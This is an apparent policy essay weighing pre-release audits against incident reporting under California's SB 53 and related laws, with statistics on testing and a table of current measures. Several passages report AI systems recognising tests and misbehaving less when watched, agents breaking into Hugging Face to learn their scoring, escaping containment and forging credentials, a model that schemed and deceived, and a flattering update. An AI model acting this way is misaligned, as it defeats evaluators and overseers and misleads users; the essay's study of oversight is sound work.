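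Whether penalties encourage concealment, the usual objection to them, depends on what the state punishes and how often it finds out. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $5 million in lost business, and an exposed cover-up would cost it $20 million in penalties, legal fees and lost trust. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, concealment costs an average of $2 million, less than reporting. At 30 percent it costs $6 million, so reporting is cheaper even though the penalty hasn't changed. Protecting contractors who speak up, or giving Cal OES the power to inspect logs, might therefore improve reporting more than a larger fine would.

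## Whether reports after release can do the work of audits before it

SB 53 requires incident reports but no audits. This makes sense if regulators can learn from failures after release what auditors would have told them before it, at less cost and without delaying releases, but much less sense if the worst failures come without warning.

### The argument for reporting

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and two other Stanford researchers make a detailed case for reporting. They start from the fact that many AI risks depend on who uses a model and for what. If a software firm adapts a frontier model for hospitals and accidentally weakens a safeguard, for example, no auditor could have found the problem before the model's release, because the hospital product did not exist yet.

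An auditor can at least try to test a "known unknown", such as how a model will behave when a bank uses it to approve loans. Nobody can write a test for an "unknown unknown", such as an ability that neither the developer nor the auditor expected, but a reporting system can still pick one up.

Reports would also help lawmakers decide which rules they need. US regulators of drugs, road vehicles and consumer products can already act against some unsafe or deceptive products that use AI. Reports could show where those powers are insufficient, or that a widely feared harm rarely happens. Without such evidence, a legislature that sets up a licensing system has to guess which rules are needed. California has adjusted a reporting law in this way before, amending its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive information, such as biometric data.

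Another advantage of incident reports is that an actual event triggers them. A company that assesses its own risks every quarter can choose what to emphasize, but it has less choice after someone is injured. This advantage is weaker for deception by a model, because under SB 53 the company must first judge how much the deception increases catastrophic risk.

Governments must also pay for trained staff and technical systems before licensing and auditing produce any benefit, and they have little money for either. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon had invested $4 billion in a single developer, Anthropic. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), which three of the four researchers also wrote, argues that a government can start a reporting system small and expand it, without massive new spending or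 a new agency.

But reporting is not always cheap. The federal cybersecurity agency, cited as one of its success stories, has a budget of just under $3 billion, which is described as "relatively modest." Cost is also a stronger argument against licensing, which needs government examiners, than against audits that developers pay for themselves.

Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared 11 systems in detail. Their review is useful evidence about how to design a reporting system, but it can't show how much harm reporting would prevent in AI. They acknowledge that people can report only what they recognize as a failure, and that starting with a narrow list of severe events could direct scarce resources to speculative harms. They describe reports as a complement to testing, not a replacement for it.

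### How much a clean test proves

There is also a statistical reason to doubt tests before release. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time somebody uses it, and testers run n independent tests that resemble real use. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance at 5 percent:

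(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Testers who see no failures can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The table applies this to a model that people use 100 million times a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
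| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A model that passes 10,000 tests might never fail, but passing them doesn't prove that it won't.

The public runs through cases much faster than any tester. At 100 million uses a day, a model that failed 3 times in 10,000 would typically fail within seconds of its release. A good reporting system could detect this quickly, but a slow one would allow a lot of harm. At that rate, the model would fail 30,000 times a day, or 450,000 times in the 15 days that SB 53 allows for a report.

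Auditors choose their tests rather than sampling at random. To check whether a model will help make nerve gas, they use requests designed to get that help. If a dangerous flaw appears once in 10 million ordinary conversations, random testing would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance of finding it. An auditor who knows which disguised requests tend to defeat safeguards might find it in an afternoon. A clean result from a skilled search is therefore more reassuring than one from the same number of random tests, though nobody can say exactly how much more, since that depends on the auditor's skill, time and access to the model.

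Attackers also search for flaws, and they have more time than auditors. If a flaw takes an average of 5,000 hours of searching to find, auditors who spend 200 hours have about a 4 percent chance of finding it. If outsiders spend 200,000 hours probing the model in the first month after release, they can expect to find it about 40 times.

### Models that recognize tests

Both the formula and the reply assume that a model behaves the same in tests as in real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the human comparison group reached 92 percent.

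Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. A 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models secretly broke rules less often when researchers made them more aware of being in a test, and more often when researchers made them less aware.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 clearly knew that software was scoring them, since they broke in mainly to learn how the scoring worked. A score from such a test may reflect the agents' ability to manipulate the scoring more than the skill the developer wanted to measure.

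A model that misbehaves only when it does not recognize a test will pass any number of tests that it does recognize. Auditors can reduce this problem by building tests from records of real conversations, or by examining the model's internal activity for signs that it has recognized a test. Incident reports largely avoid the problem because they concern real use, but an agent that hides its actions from testers may also hide them from the people who would have to file the report.

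### Checks tied to a release date

When an audit must finish before release, nearly everybody at the company has a reason to rush it. If each day of delay costs a developer $5 million in sales, giving the auditor one more week would cost $35 million, perhaps just after a competitor has launched its own model. The developer's safety researchers may also have to drop more useful work to meet the date. A new legal requirement could therefore produce a rushed audit that the company could still cite as proof of safety.

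The nonprofit evaluator METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that a model can do harm before the public can use it, though tying checks to a release suggests otherwise. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and staff can misuse it or lose control of it. A developer's best model may also stay inside the company for months, doing important work that no release-based audit would examine. If the rules are burdensome enough, the company may prefer to keep it there.

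One alternative is to inspect developers on a fixed schedule, such as every three months. SB 53 already does something similar with the summaries of internal risk that large developers send to Cal OES. There is less pressure to finish early if no launch depends on the result. But an inspection in January can't directly assess a model that the company finishes in February and uses internally until April. The inspectors have to assume that the new model is similar enough to the old one, or that the safeguards have enough margin for a more capable one. These assumptions become less safe as development speeds up.

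Auditors could also examine the company's policies for deciding when to test and what to disclose. That would cover unreleased models without a separate audit of each one, although a sensible policy doesn't guarantee good tests.

### Harm that a report comes too late to prevent

A report can prevent only the harm that comes after the event it describes. If a fault would injure twenty people one after another, a prompt report of the first injury might prevent the other nineteen. If the first event is an engineered pandemic, the report can at best help limit the damage and prevent a second pandemic.

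The idea of adverse event reporting comes from drug regulation, whose history supports this objection. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its manufacturer had sold without any safety testing. As Gailmard and colleagues themselves recount, Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale. It did not require companies to report harmful reactions until 1962. The reports that California's advisers held up as a model supplemented testing before sale and never replaced it.

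Repairs can also come too late. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, so a report can only warn people about a danger that nobody can remove.

Whether reports after release can do the work of audits depends largely on whether smaller incidents precede catastrophes. OpenAI saw warning signs for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and a rule requiring reports of near misses would have covered some of them. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to multiple apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons, and every failed attempt is a chance to strengthen safeguards before one succeeds. But SB 53 does not usually require a report of either kind of warning. Relying on reports would be much easier to defend if California's law required reports of near misses, though even then the first serious attempt might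 succeed.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence, but incident reports provide some of that evidence only after the harm lawmakers want to avoid has occurred.

The Hugging Face attack also raises problems for supporters of audits. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a requirement to audit models before release would not have covered it. The incident also began in a safety test. Mandatory testing would mean more tests of dangerous abilities, often with the safeguards switched off, and each would need much better containment than OpenAI's test had.

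### What auditors have found and missed

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of one of California's recent auditing bills, gives several examples of successful audits. One found that American Airlines' booking software listed the airline's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported racial bias in a program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes. In 2020 Twitter users noticed that the site's image-cropping tool favored white faces over Black ones, and the company later confirmed it. These examples show what outside scrutiny can achieve, but they support audits in general better than audits before release, because all three systems were already in use.

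In 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research tested an early version and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using that version even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version after further training. No incident report could have given this warning, since nobody outside the testing had yet been harmed. But Anthropic had invited Apollo to test the model and was free to ignore the advice.

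Tests before release can miss a problem, as they did with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. According to OpenAI's account, its standard tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It started to withdraw the update within days, after users complained. These tests were internal. An independent auditor working from the same list of risks might also have missed the problem, or might have taken the expert testers more seriously.

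A developer with a good record on testing can still have an accident. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, crediting its broad set of evaluations and its work with a variety of external testers. The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. External testers mostly examine what a model can do, but the July failure was in how OpenAI contained and supervised its own test.

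A compliance audit might have been more useful in that case. An auditor reviewing OpenAI's internal controls could have asked who had the authority to stop a test and whether alerts reached that person, which would have mattered in June, when an alert did not stop the tests. But an annual audit might have come months too early or too late, and an auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own rules may not ask whether those rules are adequate.

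### Which risks suit which method

Nearly everyone who has studied the question treats audits and reports as complements. Testing before release is "important, but it is not enough", according to Stanford HAI. *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, lists both third-party audits and adverse event reporting among the ways Bommasani and colleagues wanted California to gather evidence. The disagreement is mostly about which should come first when money and political support are limited.

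Audits and reports together can stop more faults than either alone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 dangerous faults exist, auditors find 60 of them before release, and reports lead to repairs in time for half of those that reach the public. Audits alone would stop 60 faults, reports alone would stop 50, and the two together would stop 80. If another fault would cause a catastrophe the first time it appeared, auditors would still have a 60 percent chance of finding it, but a report would come too late to prevent that catastrophe. Combining the two would also help less if both missed the same faults, for example because a model hid its behavior from testers and users.

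| Risk | Checks before release | Reports after the event |
|---|---|---|
| Expert help with a biological weapon | Well suited: specialists can test for the ability, and the harm could be irreversible | Useful mainly for attempts that fail |
| Dangerous medical advice in a customer's product | Limited, because the product may not exist yet | Well suited, if hospitals know where to report |
| Psychological harm over months of conversation | Poorly suited, because most tests are short | Useful, if officials also know how many people use the model |
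| Theft of model weights | Useful, if auditors examine the company's security | Too late to undo the theft, but perhaps in time to warn others |
| Agents escaping during training or testing | Too late, if the only check comes just before release | Useful, if the law covers near misses and internal use |

The case for audits before release is strongest when the harm would be sudden and irreversible and specialists already know what to look for. Reports are better for harm that builds gradually or depends on how customers use a model. Neither method works well for agents that escape. Preventing escapes requires supervision during training and testing, along with prompt reports when something goes wrong.

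Reports and audits can also improve each other. Gailmard and colleagues describe a cycle in which developers use real-world failures to improve the next round of tests. If one developer reports that an agent forged credentials, auditors could check every other developer's next model for the same behavior. SB 53's limits on sharing reports make this harder.

The 2025 California report raises the idea of excusing developers of well-tested models from mandatory incident reports. This would reward careful testing, but the information lost seems to matter more. A well-tested model fails in ways its testers didn't anticipate, so officials would probably learn more from its failures than from those of a badly tested model. A lower fee or a simpler form would reward testing without losing that information.

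### What the law requires

Only some of the recent activity on audits has produced binding law. The table separates rules that were enacted or in force as of December 2026 from those that politicians had only proposed.

| Measure | Status | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Law, in force | None required, but large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| California, SB 813 | Law, takes effect January 1, 2027 | A voluntary system of independent verifiers |
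| California, AB 1405 | Law, signed in September 2026 | A registry and professional standards for AI auditors |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law, takes effect January 1, 2027 | No yearly audit like the one in Illinois |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law, takes effect January 1, 2027 | A yearly compliance audit of large developers |
| California, November recommendations | Proposal | Mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment |
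| Great American AI Act | Draft of a federal bill | Verification of large developers twice a year |

Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law sets up independent verification organizations to assess AI systems and models for safety risks. The state's Government Operations Agency will oversee them, and the law calls for requirements on their expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the system as voluntary.

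A 2025 version of SB 813 would have given companies a strong reason to volunteer for checks. If a private body had certified a model, courts would have started by presuming that its developer was not liable for harm the model caused. McNerney's office mentions no such protection in its summary of the final law. Without it, a developer's reasons to volunteer would be to protect its reputation or to prepare for a time when the checks become compulsory.

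AB 1405, the companion law, regulates the auditors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version, *AB 1405* (2025), describes rules that would have barred auditors from having any financial interest in the company they audit, apart from their fee, and from taking a job there within a year of the audit. Auditors would also have had to keep their records for ten years. These rules resemble those for accountants and have the same weakness, because the company still chooses and pays its auditor.

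That version applied only to audits that another state law required, so it could not have affected frontier developers until the Legislature passed such a requirement. As of July 2026, the Legislature had never passed an audit requirement for AI, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, although legislators had included audits in bills on frontier models, chatbots, healthcare and automated decisions.

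In a letter opposing AB 1405, business groups called the market for AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standards, professional rules and resources. The committee concluded that the main obstacle to audits was the lack of a system for deciding who may conduct them and by what standards, not a lack of interest. The two new laws try to provide that system. But auditing firms have little reason to hire and train staff until somebody has to buy their services, so a registry of auditors may stay short while audits remain optional.

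Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring each large developer to hire a third-party auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the act, explains any material departures from it, and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have enough authority to carry out the rules. State officials can see the full report, and the company must publish a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

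The Illinois audit checks compliance, so the state won't require anybody to test a new model before its release. Illinois is still the most relevant American experiment in how audits and incident reports compare, because the same companies will have to undergo audits and report incidents. If an auditor finds an incident that a company should have reported but didn't, the state will learn something it couldn't have learned from either system alone.

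New York's law requires no similar audit. In Europe, companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. They can skip the testing if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they can't find a suitable evaluator. This requirement is closer to a pre-release audit than anything in the American laws, but signing the Code is voluntary.

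### What is still a proposal

Newsom's September 18 executive order binds state agencies, not AI companies. According to *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules* (Kuang, 2026), the agencies had until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, including on external safety evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of the frameworks that SB 53 requires, and an emergency shutoff for dangerous models. They also had to recommend how to extend incident reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The order did not itself require companies to build a shutoff (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

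The recommendations of November 18 call for independent testing, wider incident reporting, and baseline safety standards set by the state rather than by each company. California's governor also wants the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Testing during training would avoid much of the rush before a launch and would cover models that a company never releases. But it would be expensive and would give outsiders access to a developer's most valuable secrets. Lawmakers would have to decide who pays the testers, what happens when a model fails, and how to keep the tests themselves from causing incidents. Widening the reporting rules would be much simpler, since the reporting channel already exists and the Legislature would mainly have to change a definition.

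U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, large developers would hire a federally licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would check whether the company had complied with the act and whether its framework and risk controls were adequate. The Illinois audit does not have to assess adequacy. A federal center would review the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General.

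Anthropic has proposed even stricter rules. In 2024 it favored developing third-party tests gradually, because nobody yet knew which standards would work. But in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release. Like OpenAI's proposal on incident reporting, such rules may be easier for a large company to afford than for its smaller rivals.

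Anthropic's accompanying framework has developers engage evaluators regularly instead of only before each release. The evaluators would see the developer's unredacted risk reports and most capable models, and would publish any disagreement with the developer's conclusions. The framework also suggests government or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on the companies they examine.

California could act first. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). SB 813 takes effect the same month, so the state may be choosing its first voluntary verifiers while legislators debate whether to make verification compulsory.
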